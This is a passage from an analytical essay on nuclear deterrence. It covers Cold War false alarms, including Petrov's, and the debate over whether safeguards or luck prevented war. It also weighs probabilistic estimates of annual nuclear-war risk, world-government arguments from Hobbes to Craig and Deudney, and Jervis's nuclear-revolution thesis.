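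A similar false alarm had happened on 28 October 1962, the day after the B-59 incident. NORAD received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, and learned that it was false only when nothing exploded. A radar operator had loaded a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba. Sagan uses this as an example of how little the armed forces learned from their mistakes, and the 1979 alert strengthens his point. After that alert, NORAD built a separate test site to keep tests off the live warning system.

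The alarm of 3 June 1980 came from broken equipment. Soon after two in the morning, SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, and then about two hundred. SAC told bomber crews to start their engines. When its officers called NORAD, they learned that no satellite or radar had detected anything, and the numbers on the screens kept changing in ways that made no sense. Three days later the fault returned while engineers were trying to reproduce it.

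They traced it to a 46-cent computer chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to test its lines to the other command posts. These had the same form as an attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and the failing chip changed some of the zeros to twos. As at Thule, a check on the warning system could itself cause a false warning. NORAD then changed the messages so they no longer resembled a warning, and added a check for errors.

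Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, later said that his military aide called him at three in the morning to report the launch of a couple of hundred Soviet missiles, then called again to report about 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone the president when the aide called a third time to say it was a false alarm. The hour fits the alert of 3 June 1980 much better than the daytime alert of November 1979, to which writers usually date the story.

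Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated, and in October 1980 they reported 147 false indications over eighteen months that were serious enough for officers to have to judge whether they meant an attack. Officials could fairly say that the procedure had worked every time. In both 1979 and 1980, officers checked the screens against the sensors and found the error before the president would have had to consider a launch. But neither alarm came during a crisis, when officers would have had more reason to believe it and Soviet commanders might have noticed the bombers and reacted.

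### The Soviet false alarm, 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union also had a false alarm, at a time when its relations with Washington were at their lowest for many years. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, computers at a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real.

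He reported a false alarm. He later said that nobody would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, that he did not trust the new satellite system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also said he had been far from certain and thought the odds were about even. Engineers concluded that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile flames.

Most of what historians know about that night comes from Petrov and from Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who made the story public in the 1990s. Petrov's defenders say that if he had confirmed the attack, frightened leaders would have had only minutes to decide. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks they would have waited for radar confirmation. The Russian government likewise said in 2006 that no single officer could have started or prevented a war. If the radars had shown no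 missiles, Petrov's judgement would have been only one of several barriers to a launch. But his superiors would still have spent those minutes believing that missiles were on their way, and nobody knows what orders they would have given.

### What people mean by luck

Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised President Kennedy during the missile crisis, wrote in 1969 that "plain dumb luck" had got the country through it. Acheson had argued for an immediate air strike and lost, so he had a reason to deny that Kennedy's blockade deserved the credit. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, had favoured the blockade and had no such reason. At a conference in Havana in 1992, he learned that Soviet forces in Cuba had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons during the crisis and might have used them against an American invasion. In the film *The Fog of War* (2003) he said,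 "It was luck that prevented nuclear war," and added that Kennedy, Khrushchev and Castro had all been rational.

McNamara could not have known what Soviet officers would have done if the Americans had landed, but he is a more reliable witness to what he and his colleagues did not know in 1962. However well they understood what a nuclear war would do, they were weighing an invasion without knowing that it might start one.

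In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), the French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas criticises scholars for failing to account for the part luck played in avoiding nuclear war, which political and military leaders have long admitted. To make "luck" more precise, he separates good outcomes that people secured by controlling the weapons from those that their control did not secure. A driver who sees a lorry and brakes in time avoids a crash by control, but one who falls asleep and drifts across an empty road is lucky, even if his brakes work perfectly.

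On this definition, a lucky outcome can also be a likely one. If the road is empty nine nights in ten, the sleeping driver will probably survive, but his driving isn't what saves him. Luck can also come from somebody's good character. If Arkhipov did talk his captain out of firing, he showed courage and sense, but the Soviet government had done little to make sure that someone like him would be aboard.

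Pelopidas argued in an earlier article, *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is dangerous. People who remember only that past crises ended well may take greater risks in the next one, and he warned that the last senior witnesses of the missile crisis were dying. Waltz's critics have a similar fear about leaders who are sure that the other side will back down.

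### The case for the safeguards

In *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), the French strategic analyst Bruno Tertrais rejects the claim that the world survived by luck. He reviewed 37 known episodes: 12 technical incidents and 25 alleged nuclear crises. He concluded that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant", and that with rare exceptions the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been responsible, prudent and careful.

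The two American alarms support him well. The officers on duty followed a procedure meant for this kind of error, and it would probably have worked with other officers. In *How Dangerous?*, a sceptical essay on nuclear fears, the historian Francis Gavin (2020) goes further and suggests that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis. Part of the reason may be that a false alarm in quiet times makes little sense to the people who see it. Petrov doubted his computers partly because what they reported did not look like a real attack.

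*Too Close for Comfort*, which the British research institute Chatham House published in 2014, takes the opposite view of much the same history. Pelopidas and three co-authors wrote that individuals had several times "saved the day", often by disobeying protocol or political guidance. Tertrais agrees that human judgement prevented disaster, but he considers that judgement part of the system, because armed forces choose and train steady people for these jobs, while the Chatham House writers consider it good luck.

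Tertrais's argument is stronger in the cases where an officer followed his instructions. It is much harder to credit the system when an officer stopped a colleague from doing something the system had left him free to do. The Soviet Navy had trained Savitsky as well as Arkhipov. Tertrais's "rare exceptions" also matter more here than they would in most professions, because one exception in a crisis might be enough to start a nuclear war.

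### Telling a safeguard from a lucky escape

If each of the four incidents had had an even chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of surviving all four would have been one in sixteen. The world's survival is therefore fairly good evidence against odds that bad. But if each had a one-in-ten chance of ending in war, the world would have survived all four about two times in three (0.9^4 ≈ 0.66). We therefore can't tell much from the record about whether the danger each time was one in ten, which would be appalling, or one in a million.

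The list of incidents is also unreliable. Andrew Bennett, a political scientist, points out that it will stay biased and incomplete because governments keep the records secret, though he thinks a better list could set a lower limit on the risk. Only incidents that really were close can count toward that limit, and experts dispute which ones were, as Chatham House (2022) acknowledges in a later paper. The list probably leaves out some incidents and exaggerates others. The officers in Montana hid what they had done, and the story of B-59 stayed secret for decades. But retired officers and magazine writers have reason to make a story more dramatic, and people remember one brave man's veto more easily than a muddled conversation in a submarine.

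A better method is to ask how each incident would have ended if one thing had been different, such as the officer on duty. In June 1980 the alarm would almost certainly still have stopped, since anyone could telephone NORAD. Nobody can be confident of the same outcome on B-59. Petrov's case lies between them, because another officer might have passed on the warning, but the radars would have shown nothing. It also matters how many independent checks were left when the alarm stopped. A mistake that the first of five checks catches is routine, while one that only the last check catches is a near disaster, even though both end the same way.

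The armed forces could supply stronger evidence than historians can. If commanders ran realistic drills without telling the crews they were drills, they would learn how often officers accept a false warning or fire without proper authority. Such tests are risky, and governments would be unlikely to publish the results. The response to past failures is easier to observe. NORAD's separate test site and new messages are signs that the military learned from them. The plan to keep flying armed bombers over Thule suggests otherwise, as does Sagan's finding that SAC repeated some of the accident-prone practices of October 1962 when American forces went on alert during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war.

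Better safeguards against false alarms can weaken the threat to retaliate. Schelling's radar crew faced this trade-off, and an officer who distrusts his computers, as Petrov did, would also be slow to report a real attack. Only a country with a second-strike capability can safely rely on such officers. In the Tampa alert of 1962, NORAD learned the alert was false by waiting to see whether anything exploded. It could wait because the United States was far stronger than the Soviet Union and a single missile could not have disarmed it.

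Sagan wanted the United States and Russia to become more like some of the newest nuclear states, with very small arsenals, warheads stored apart from the missiles, and civilians in charge of the warheads. Separate storage prevents a crew from firing a warhead by mistake. But warheads in a few storehouses are easier to destroy in a surprise attack, and if both sides rushed to fit them to missiles during a crisis, each might think the other was preparing to strike. Wohlstetter had spent the 1950s trying to protect American forces from that kind of danger.

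## How long it can last: long-run risk and the return of the world-state argument

We can't tell from the near misses how dangerous deterrence is in an average year, and this matters more the longer governments mean to rely on it. James Schlesinger, a former American secretary of defense, thought the United States would need nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity". McNamara thought that depending on it for so long "will destroy nations". Martin Hellman, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford University, quotes both men in a chapter on nuclear risk. Which of them is right depends on whether the yearly chance of war keeps falling or stays above some minimum level.

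### What 77 years without nuclear war can prove

The world has had rival nuclear powers since the Soviet test of August 1949, and no two of them fought a nuclear war in the 77 years to 2026. If the chance of such a war was the same every year, p, then the chance of getting through 77 years without one is (1 − p)^77, which is about 5 percent when p is 3.8 percent. By the usual statistical standard, we can therefore reject a constant annual risk above about 3.8 percent, but not a lower one.

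| Constant yearly risk | Chance of 77 years without nuclear war | Chance of nuclear war in the next 100 years | Chance of nuclear war in the next 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.3% | 79% | 26% | 78% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% | 99% |
| 2% | 21% | 87% | over 99% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 98% | over 99% |

The peace since 1949 is some evidence for a low risk, because peace was more likely if the risk was low. Someone who thought in 1949 that annual risks of 0.1 percent and 1 percent were equally probable should now favour the lower figure by about two to one, because peace until 2026 had a 93 percent chance at 0.1 percent and a 46 percent chance at 1 percent. Reaching odds of ten to one would take roughly another 180 years of peace. Ruling out a risk of 0.1 percent as confidently as we can now rule out 3.8 percent would take about 3,000 years of peace in all.

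Even a 0.1 percent annual risk of war adds up to a 39 percent chance within five centuries. Someone who accepts the two-to-one odds should put the chance at about 27 percent over the next century and 59 percent over the next five.

The most doubtful assumption here is that the risk is constant. October 1962 was surely more dangerous than October 1992. If the risk varied, the record limits only its average, and an average drawn mostly from a contest between two powers may be a poor guide to a world with nine nuclear states. A constant rate is a reasonable forecast when nobody knows when the next crisis will come, but it ignores anything that pushes the risk steadily up or down. The calculation also treats the years as independent, although governments may learn from a scare or grow careless after surviving one. The even odds assumed for 1949 are also only an illustration. Someone who started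 at ten to one in favour of the lower risk would now be at about twenty to one.

If the risk of nuclear war keeps falling, the long-run prospect is very different. Suppose the risk is 1 percent this year and each year's risk is one-fiftieth smaller than the last. The yearly risks then sum to 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5 over all future time, and the chance that a nuclear war ever happens is about 39 percent (1 − e^−0.5). A constant risk of 0.1 percent starts ten times lower, but its sum reaches 0.5 after 500 years and keeps rising. Over the very long run, whether the risk keeps falling matters more than how high it is now.

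Some people doubt that the peace is evidence at all, because of survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a danger only from those who came through it. If you ask soldiers at a reunion how dangerous their war was, you won't hear from the dead. Similarly, a nuclear war that killed everybody would leave nobody to count the peaceful years, so anyone able to ask will find that no such war has happened. They would find this whether the yearly risk was 0.1 percent or 10 percent, so it doesn't favour either figure.

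The main objection is that most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors, who would know that a war had happened. Suppose one nuclear war in ten would kill everyone. If we count only the histories in which somebody is left, 77 years of peace still move the odds in the earlier example to about 1.9 to one. If half would kill everyone, the odds move to about 1.5 to one. So the bias weakens the evidence, but removes it completely only for wars that would leave nobody alive.

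### Estimates built from smaller failures

Engineers who want to know how likely a nuclear power station is to melt down can't wait for enough meltdowns to count. They estimate how often pumps, valves and operators fail, and work out how often enough of them would fail together. Hellman proposed doing the same for deterrence and in 2008 tried it on one route to war, a crisis over Cuba. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, breaks this route into four steps:

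1. Something happens that could start a major crisis.
2. A crisis follows.
3. Somebody uses a nuclear weapon.
4. The fighting grows into a full-scale nuclear war.

He counted three possible starting events in about fifty years, or 6 percent a year, one of which became a major crisis. He gave such a crisis a 10 to 50 percent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon. His final range for a full-scale war was 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year, which implies the same 10 to 50 percent chance that the use of a nuclear weapon would lead to full-scale war (0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002, and 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005).

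Hellman calls this range a lower bound because it leaves out every other way a nuclear war could start. He puts the chance of a catastrophic failure at a modern nuclear power station below 0.0001 percent a year, which would make deterrence at least as dangerous as living near 200 to 5,000 of them. The first two steps in his estimate come from counting a very small number of events. The other two are judgements about how close the missile crisis came to disaster, and they account for the whole 25-fold gap between the ends of his range. The range is a lower bound only if those judgements are right. Tertrais, who thinks the world was never very close to nuclear war, would presumably choose much lower figures for them.

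Eight months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the risk of nuclear war to Russian roulette. He thought the world had been pulling the trigger once every fifteen years before the invasion and would pull it once a year while the war lasted. With a six-chambered revolver, that means a risk of about 1.2 percent a year before the war and 17 percent a year during it. The war continued for more than three years without anyone using a nuclear weapon. This is only weak evidence against his estimate, because even at 17 percent a year the chance of getting through three years was 58 percent.

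Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, studied a war that begins when the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles in response. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that must happen together to cause a disaster. When one American sensor detects a possible attack, officers hold a conference to check it. If a different kind of sensor seems to confirm the attack, they hold a more serious conference. If the attack still looks real, they brief the president, who must decide whether to launch before the missiles land. From 1977 to 1983, officers held 43 to 255 conferences of the first kind each year, and either none or two of the more serious kind.

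As far as anyone knows, no American president has ever had to make that decision. Barrett and colleagues knew of one case in Russia, in 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket set off a warning and the country's leaders decided not to launch. To estimate the failure rate of a safeguard that has never failed, they began by treating every rate as equally likely and then adjusted for the times the safeguard had worked. After n successes and no failures, the average estimate is 1 / (n + 2). A safeguard that has worked 98 times gets a failure rate of 1 percent, while one that has worked once gets 33 percent. This method gives an untested safeguard a high failure rate, which may be prudent but isn't evidence that the safeguard is likely to fail.

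They assumed that a Russian-American crisis had a 0 to 6 percent chance of starting in a given year, most likely 2 percent, and would last 13 to 30 days. They ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. The median risk of a mistaken launch was 0.9 percent a year and the mean was 2 percent, with nine in ten results between 0.02 and 7 percent. When they assumed that leaders would never believe a false alarm in quiet times, the median fell to 0.3 percent and the mean to 1 percent. On their main assumptions, about half of the risk comes from false alarms in quiet times.

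As a check, they calculated that the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 ruled out a constant annual risk above 8 percent, well above their mean. With 51 years to 2026, the same test rules out anything above about 5.7 percent, so the top of their range now looks too high. The median is still plausible, since at 0.9 percent a year the world would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through 51 years.

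Barrett and colleagues warned that their method probably overestimates some inputs and that their model leaves out many ways for things to go wrong. They advised readers to pay more attention to ranges and trends than to any single figure. Their comparisons between policies are therefore more useful than their estimate of the risk. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to check a warning, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. If both took their missiles off alert half the time without revealing when, it would fall to 0.5 percent.

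The median is close to Hellman's rough guess of 1 percent a year for all causes, but this agreement is not much reassurance, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis figures from him. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) later tried to cover more kinds of war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* describes 14 ways a nuclear war could start and lists 60 historical incidents that might have led to one. They presented the list as a first step towards an estimate and did not give a probability. Baum has written that the risk is hard to analyse because a nuclear war would be complex and largely unprecedented, and that few people have tried.

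Forecasters can also ask about particular stages of a conflict. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) suggests using forecasts to help governments manage escalation once two nuclear-armed states are fighting. To get a yearly risk from such forecasts, we would also need to know how often these conflicts begin.

### Whether major war was dying out anyway

Waltz credited nuclear weapons with the long peace, and his critics credited luck. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the peace would probably have lasted even if nobody had invented the bomb. He gave four reasons:

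- The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and few of those who remembered it would have risked another.
- The United States and the Soviet Union, the only countries able to start a new world war, had both won the last one and were fairly content with the result.
- Soviet leaders wanted to spread communism, but by revolution and subversion, and they had always been wary of provoking a major war.
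- Leaders believed that even a small war between the two sides could grow into a ruinous one, with or without nuclear weapons.

Mueller also argued that American industry would have deterred Stalin by itself. During the war the United States had taken eight million of its ablest men out of the workforce and still raised industrial output by 15 percent a year. It had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks and over half a pound of food a day for every Soviet soldier. If Soviet troops had overrun Western Europe, Stalin, like Japan after Pearl Harbor, could not have stopped the Americans from arming and coming back.

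Mueller saw this as part of a longer trend in which developed countries had been giving up war with each other, and he thought a conflict on the scale of the Second World War had become so improbable as to be obsolescent. But the First World War was horrifying too, and it did not prevent the Second. Mueller replied that most countries had learned the lesson, and that there would probably have been no second war if Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States had been the only countries able to start one. This means, however, that a single powerful government that rejects the trend can undo it.

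Some of Mueller's reasons may also not last. Few people now alive remember the Second World War, and Soviet communism is gone. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that a large European state could still try to conquer its neighbour, though it was not a major war in his sense.

In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether the long peace needs a special explanation. He used 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to build models in which the rate of new wars and the spread of their sizes never change. He then calculated how often such a world would, by chance, have a period as peaceful as the decades after 1945. It happened often enough that the long peace was not statistically unusual. Clauset calculated that the peace would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years to count as a significant trend.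 The statistics of war therefore cannot yet confirm either Mueller's trend or Waltz's nuclear peace, though something may still have changed in 1945, because a test on so few large wars could easily miss a real change.

If Mueller is right, the chance that a government will choose to start a major war is falling, and the total risk might stay limited without either deterrence or a world state. His argument is less reassuring about accidents, because governments that no longer want to fight can still keep missiles ready to launch. Barrett and colleagues estimate, on their main assumptions, that about half of the risk of a mistaken launch arises in quiet times. Mueller could reply that a leader who finds a major war unthinkable will not believe a false alarm. That might be true, but it has been tested too rarely for anyone to know.

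### Hobbes among the nuclear powers

During the 1980s several writers suggested that nuclear weapons had strengthened an old argument for government. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people need a ruler strong enough to make and enforce laws, because otherwise they cannot be safe from each other or prosper by working together. The philosopher Gregory Kavka examined the nuclear version in *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987) and called it the Nuclear World Government Argument. According to this argument, states with nuclear weapons are in the same position as people without a ruler, so they too need a government above them.

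Hobbes did not draw this conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, he thought a world of separate states was much less miserable than a world of separate individuals, because states protect their subjects' work. A farmer could live well enough in a kingdom that was often at war. Nuclear weapons weaken this argument, since no government can protect its farmers or cities from a large nuclear attack.

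The comparison between states and individuals is flawed because Hobbes thought that even a weak man could kill a strong one, by stealth or with the help of others, and a dead man cannot hit back, whereas a state with a second-strike capability can. Two mutually vulnerable states therefore have a reason to leave each other alone that Hobbes's individuals lack. Hobbes's argument can't settle whether that reason will last for centuries, which is the point in dispute. Someone who thinks the yearly risk of nuclear war is constant will find the argument for a world sovereign persuasive, while someone who thinks the risk is falling quickly will see little need for one.

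### Wendt's world state and Deudney's union

In "Why a World State Is Inevitable" (2003), Wendt argues that a world state will come about, not only that the world needs one. As Craig reports, Wendt expects it to make and enforce law for subjects who accept its authority, and to act as a single body. He thinks small nations cannot win recognition as equals while stronger ones can threaten them, and could not trust a loose system of international agencies to protect them. With each war, more states would learn that only a common authority can secure their independence.

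One weakness of Wendt's argument is that a war may destroy the people who were supposed to learn from it. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* contrasts Wendt on this point with Deudney, who thinks states may well put up with anarchy until it ends in nuclear war. Even if Wendt is right that history is heading toward a world state, a nuclear war could come first. If a world state took 200 years to form, the chance of a nuclear war before then would be about 18 percent at a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, and 87 percent at 1 percent a year.

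In *Bounding Power* (2007), Deudney argues that political units have grown as weapons have become more destructive. Once armies could easily overrun a city or small kingdom, people needed larger states to protect them. In the twentieth century, European states proved too small to survive industrial war. Thermonuclear missiles have made even a country the size of the United States too small to protect its people. The next step would be an order that covers the whole world.

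Deudney does not think this order has to look like a large nation state. States built armies, secret services and strong executives mainly to deal with foreign enemies, and a world order would have no foreign enemies. He calls his proposed arms control union a "negarchy" and would divide its authority so that nobody could seize it. In a later paper he describes an arms control system that even the strongest states would depend on for their security.

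Craig agrees with Deudney that anarchy and nuclear weapons can't safely coexist, but he doubts that states would give up their weapons to such a system. The United States presumably would not disarm if Russian and Chinese officials dominated the institutions, and Russia and China would refuse institutions dominated by Americans. He thinks Stalin understood in 1946 that what matters about a world authority is who actually runs it. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff said the same year that even a 99 percent guarantee against Soviet cheating would not be enough.

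The problem is worse, in Craig's view, because Deudney wants the order to be liberal. In an article with John Ikenberry, Deudney called for American leadership in spreading liberal democracy, and Craig argues that only the United States could build such an order. If illiberal nuclear states stayed out, the liberal union would need nuclear weapons and a strong government to face them, so anarchy would remain and the union could not be as loose as Deudney wants. The United States could wait for Russia and China to become liberal, but they might never change. It could also seek enough nuclear superiority to force them to join, but that would risk starting the war the union was supposed to prevent.

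Deudney can partly answer this. States do not have to disarm immediately, and the 1972 treaty showed that rivals can accept limits that neither controls. He could also separate his case for arms control from his hopes for liberal democracy. But the treaty worked because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so it is weak evidence that they would ever give up the last few.

Craig concludes that only a world state can end the danger. It would have to take every nuclear weapon from states and be strong enough to stop anyone from building new ones. He thinks the great powers would have to create it by compromise, without insisting that it be liberal, and before a nuclear war, since the few survivors of a global one might recognize the need for it too late. In E-International Relations' *Interview* (2024), he admits that a world government looks like "a total impossibility, especially lately",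 but says that people who reject it should acknowledge that they accept eventual extermination. He quotes the novelist Martin Amis, who said that deterrence would have to last until the death of the sun.

Craig's challenge assumes that the risk won't fall fast enough, and that a nuclear war would kill everyone, which is far from certain. His objection to Deudney also applies to his own proposal. If Russia, China and the United States would not trust each other to run an arms control system, they have even more reason to fear a world state that holds all the weapons. Craig can reply that a true monopoly would at least protect each of them from the others' cheating, which Deudney's system could not. But they would still have to agree on who controls it, and he doesn't explain how.

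### Tyranny, civil war and the road to a world state

Kant expected laws to lose their force as a government covered more territory, so that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. A world state could therefore threaten its subjects' freedom and later fail to keep the peace. The political theorist Michael Walzer has raised a related worry that a single powerful government would wear away the differences between cultures.

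On tyranny, Deudney replies that rulers often use foreign enemies to justify conscription, heavy taxes and the suppression of dissent, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. This is an advantage, but Craig's own argument reduces it. Because nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, a world state would have to search for them forever, in every country. The power to inspect any factory or laboratory for a hidden bomb would give it a permanent excuse for repression.

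Waltz's warning about civil war also has some support in history, since strong states don't always prevent such wars. Quincy Wright, an American scholar of international law, counted 278 wars between 1480 and 1941, and 28 percent of them were civil wars.

Even a world state that would be safe once it existed might be too dangerous to create. Rousseau raised this objection in the eighteenth century against the Abbé de Saint-Pierre, who had proposed a permanent federation of European princes that would settle their disputes and make war on any member who defied it. Rousseau thought the plan perfectly rational, but he believed that only a revolution could bring it about, and he feared it might "do more harm in the moment than it would guard against for ages".

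We can put his worry into figures. Suppose the attempt to build a world state carries a one-off chance t of nuclear war, and the state is perfectly safe once built. Over T years, the attempt lowers the chance of war only if

t < 1 − (1 − p)^T,

where p is the yearly risk under deterrence. Over a century, this means that t must be below about 10 percent if p is 0.1 percent, and below about 63 percent if p is 1 percent. Someone who holds the two-to-one odds between these figures would accept a transition with up to a 27 percent chance of war. If the world state itself carried a yearly risk r of something equally bad, the limit would be 1 − ((1 − p) / (1 − r))^T. When r is as large as p, no dangerous transition is worth attempting.

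Whether it is sensible to wait also depends on the yearly risk of nuclear war. The great powers may one day trust each other more, which would make the transition to a world state safer. At a risk of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of nuclear war over fifty years of waiting is about 5 percent, which could be worth accepting for a much safer attempt. At 1 percent a year, the chance is about 39 percent, and delay is hard to defend. Craig and his critics therefore need to know the yearly risk to within a factor of ten, but they can't yet estimate it that closely from the record since 1949.

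In the meantime, governments could cut the risk of a mistaken launch to about a third by keeping submarines further away, if Barrett and colleagues are roughly right. If the risk then stayed at 0.3 percent a year, a war started by such a launch would still be likely within five centuries. But if governments cut the risk to a third again every fifty years, the chance of such a war over all future time would be only about 20 percent. They could do this without a world state, provided that new weapons and new rivalries did not push the risk back up.

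## 1989 to 2026: whether mutual vulnerability lasts

New weapons would raise the risk most if they let a country destroy its rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. The American political scientist Robert Jervis thought neither superpower would gain that ability. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), he argued that once both sides have a second-strike capability, neither can win an all-out war against the other, and that this changes how great powers treat each other. Scholars call this thesis the nuclear revolution. Thirty years later, four scholars assessed the book in *Book Review Roundtable*, with an introduction by Gavin and a reply by Jervis.

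Jervis insisted that mutual assured destruction "is a fact, not a policy". Critics of the time used the term for a plan to fire everything at the enemy's cities. He pointed out that governments could aim at silos or plan limited strikes, and both societies would still be exposed. If the theory was right, he expected that:

- the superpowers would stay at peace with each other;
- crises between them would be rare;
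- neither would press a bargaining advantage to the limit;
- the status quo would be fairly easy to maintain;
- the outcome of a dispute would not depend much on who had more weapons.

He also expected mutual vulnerability to last, because he thought that an effective shield against nuclear attack was impossible "in this century if not forever" and that each superpower would match any important weapon the other built. A government that believed him would have little reason to enter an arms race, since more missiles would not make its own cities safer.

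### How nuclear states behaved

The predictions about war and crises were fairly accurate. The superpowers never fought, and Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of nuclear strategy, notes in the roundtable that they had no great crisis after the early 1960s. The earlier crises are harder to interpret. Gavin doubts that a United States without nuclear weapons would have promised to defend West Berlin, which was a hundred miles inside hostile territory. He suggests that the weapons may have caused the Berlin crisis, kept it from becoming a war and prevented a settlement.

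India and Pakistan fit the predictions less well. In February 2019 Indian aircraft bombed a target inside Pakistan after an attack in Kashmir, and in May 2025 the two countries fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones. Charles Glaser, another contributor to the roundtable, replies that Jervis's theory covers only states that could each destroy the other's society after absorbing a first strike, and India and Pakistan may not have reached that point. If the theory is limited this way, the two conflicts may not count against it, but it covers very few pairs of states.

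The prediction about racing failed. Richard Nixon believed in the advantages of nuclear superiority, Ronald Reagan tried to escape vulnerability with a missile shield, and in 2002 George W. Bush withdrew from the 1972 treaty that had limited such shields. American war plans kept targeting Soviet and later Russian nuclear weapons and their command systems, a strategy called counterforce. Stephen Walt, a Harvard political scientist who had taught the nuclear revolution to his students for years, began to wonder how far-reaching it was. In *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"* (2010), he observed that the United States could devastate any attacker but still paid for a large navy, air force and army that it considered essential to its security.

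Jervis blamed old habits of thought. Countries had always protected themselves by destroying the enemy's forces, and officials went on planning that way after it had stopped working. Some also wanted superiority because they thought it impressed the Russians. In his reply in the roundtable, Jervis admitted that he had been describing how nuclear weapons shaped policy while complaining that policymakers ignored his description, and that he had played down this conflict because he wanted to persuade people. He also recalled that James Schlesinger, the defense secretary who expected to need deterrence in perpetuity, had asked why critics thought it dangerous for the United States to build more options if mutual vulnerability was as sturdy as they said.

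### What Soviet planners feared

Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) gives another reason why the race continued. Green thinks the nuclear balance was "more delicate, and its meaning more fluid" than Jervis's theory allows, so the two governments had real advantages to compete for. He and Austin Long had already studied Soviet fears of American superiority, and Long set out their evidence in the roundtable.

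In the late 1970s the Soviet Union had over 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons, yet a classified American review later judged that force "highly vulnerable to a US surprise attack". In the 1980s a Soviet defence adviser estimated that the land-based missiles could hit 80 targets in retaliation, rising to 100 by 1995 and 150 by 2000, while planners thought they needed to hit 200. The submarines were supposed to be safer, but they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, and the Americans had learned to follow them.

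The Soviet leadership was also unsure that anyone could give the launch order. Only the general secretary could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and the Communist Party had no settled rule for replacing him. When Brezhnev died in November 1982, officers worried about who could respond to a surprise attack. Soviet engineers later deployed Perimetr, a system that leaders could switch on in a crisis to allow a launch under certain conditions without further permission.

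Long thinks the Soviet Union could not have fixed these problems by trying harder. It was already spending perhaps 16 to 25 percent of its output on the competition, against at most 7 or 8 percent in the United States. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, complained that American children played with computers while some offices in his ministry had none. The arms control agreements made this worse for Moscow because they limited the number of weapons, where the Soviet Union could keep up, and left the two sides to compete on quality.

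These records are strong evidence against Jervis's claim that each superpower could always match the other, but weaker evidence that deterrence was close to failing. A strike on 80 American targets would have been by far the worst disaster in the country's history, and Waltz thought the prospect of losing two cities would be enough to deter Libya. The requirement of 200 targets was a planner's standard, like McNamara's.

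Jervis added in his reply that Soviet planners had to assume American sensors and missiles would work well, while American planners had to assume some would fail. The same Soviet force could therefore look too weak in Moscow and too strong in Washington. If both sides calculate this cautiously, neither will dare to attack, but both will keep building weapons. This would explain why Jervis was right about war and wrong about the arms race.

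But a government that doubts its forces can survive an attack has a reason to launch them on warning. Yuri Andropov, who succeeded Brezhnev, feared in 1983 that the Americans might soon be ready to strike, and Soviet intelligence services were searching for signs of an attack. That September, Petrov's computers reported five American missiles. Soviet vulnerability could make that false alarm more dangerous even if it wasn't great enough to tempt an American president to strike first.

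### Accurate missiles and better sensors

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), a policy brief for the Belfer Center, that nuclear forces in general have become easier to destroy. States have protected their weapons by putting them in hardened shelters, hiding them, and building so many that some would survive. Lieber and Press think that accurate missiles have made shelters less protective, better sensors have made weapons harder to hide, and arms reductions have left fewer weapons to destroy.

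According to the brief, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. Matching the 2017 chance in 1985 would have taken about 25 warheads (1 − 0.91^25 ≈ 0.91). Firing two warheads at each of 200 silos would have left about 166 intact in 1985 and about two in 2017.

Those last two silos matter if the attacker must destroy all 200. Even at 90 percent per warhead, two warheads per silo would have only about a 13 percent chance of doing so (0.99^200). Three per silo would raise the chance to 82 percent, and four, or 800 warheads in all, to 98 percent. An attacker needed roughly 98 percent confidence in the earlier illustration, where he would lose fifty times as much from a failed strike as he would gain from a successful one. The calculation assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently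 and that the victim doesn't launch his missiles before the attack arrives.

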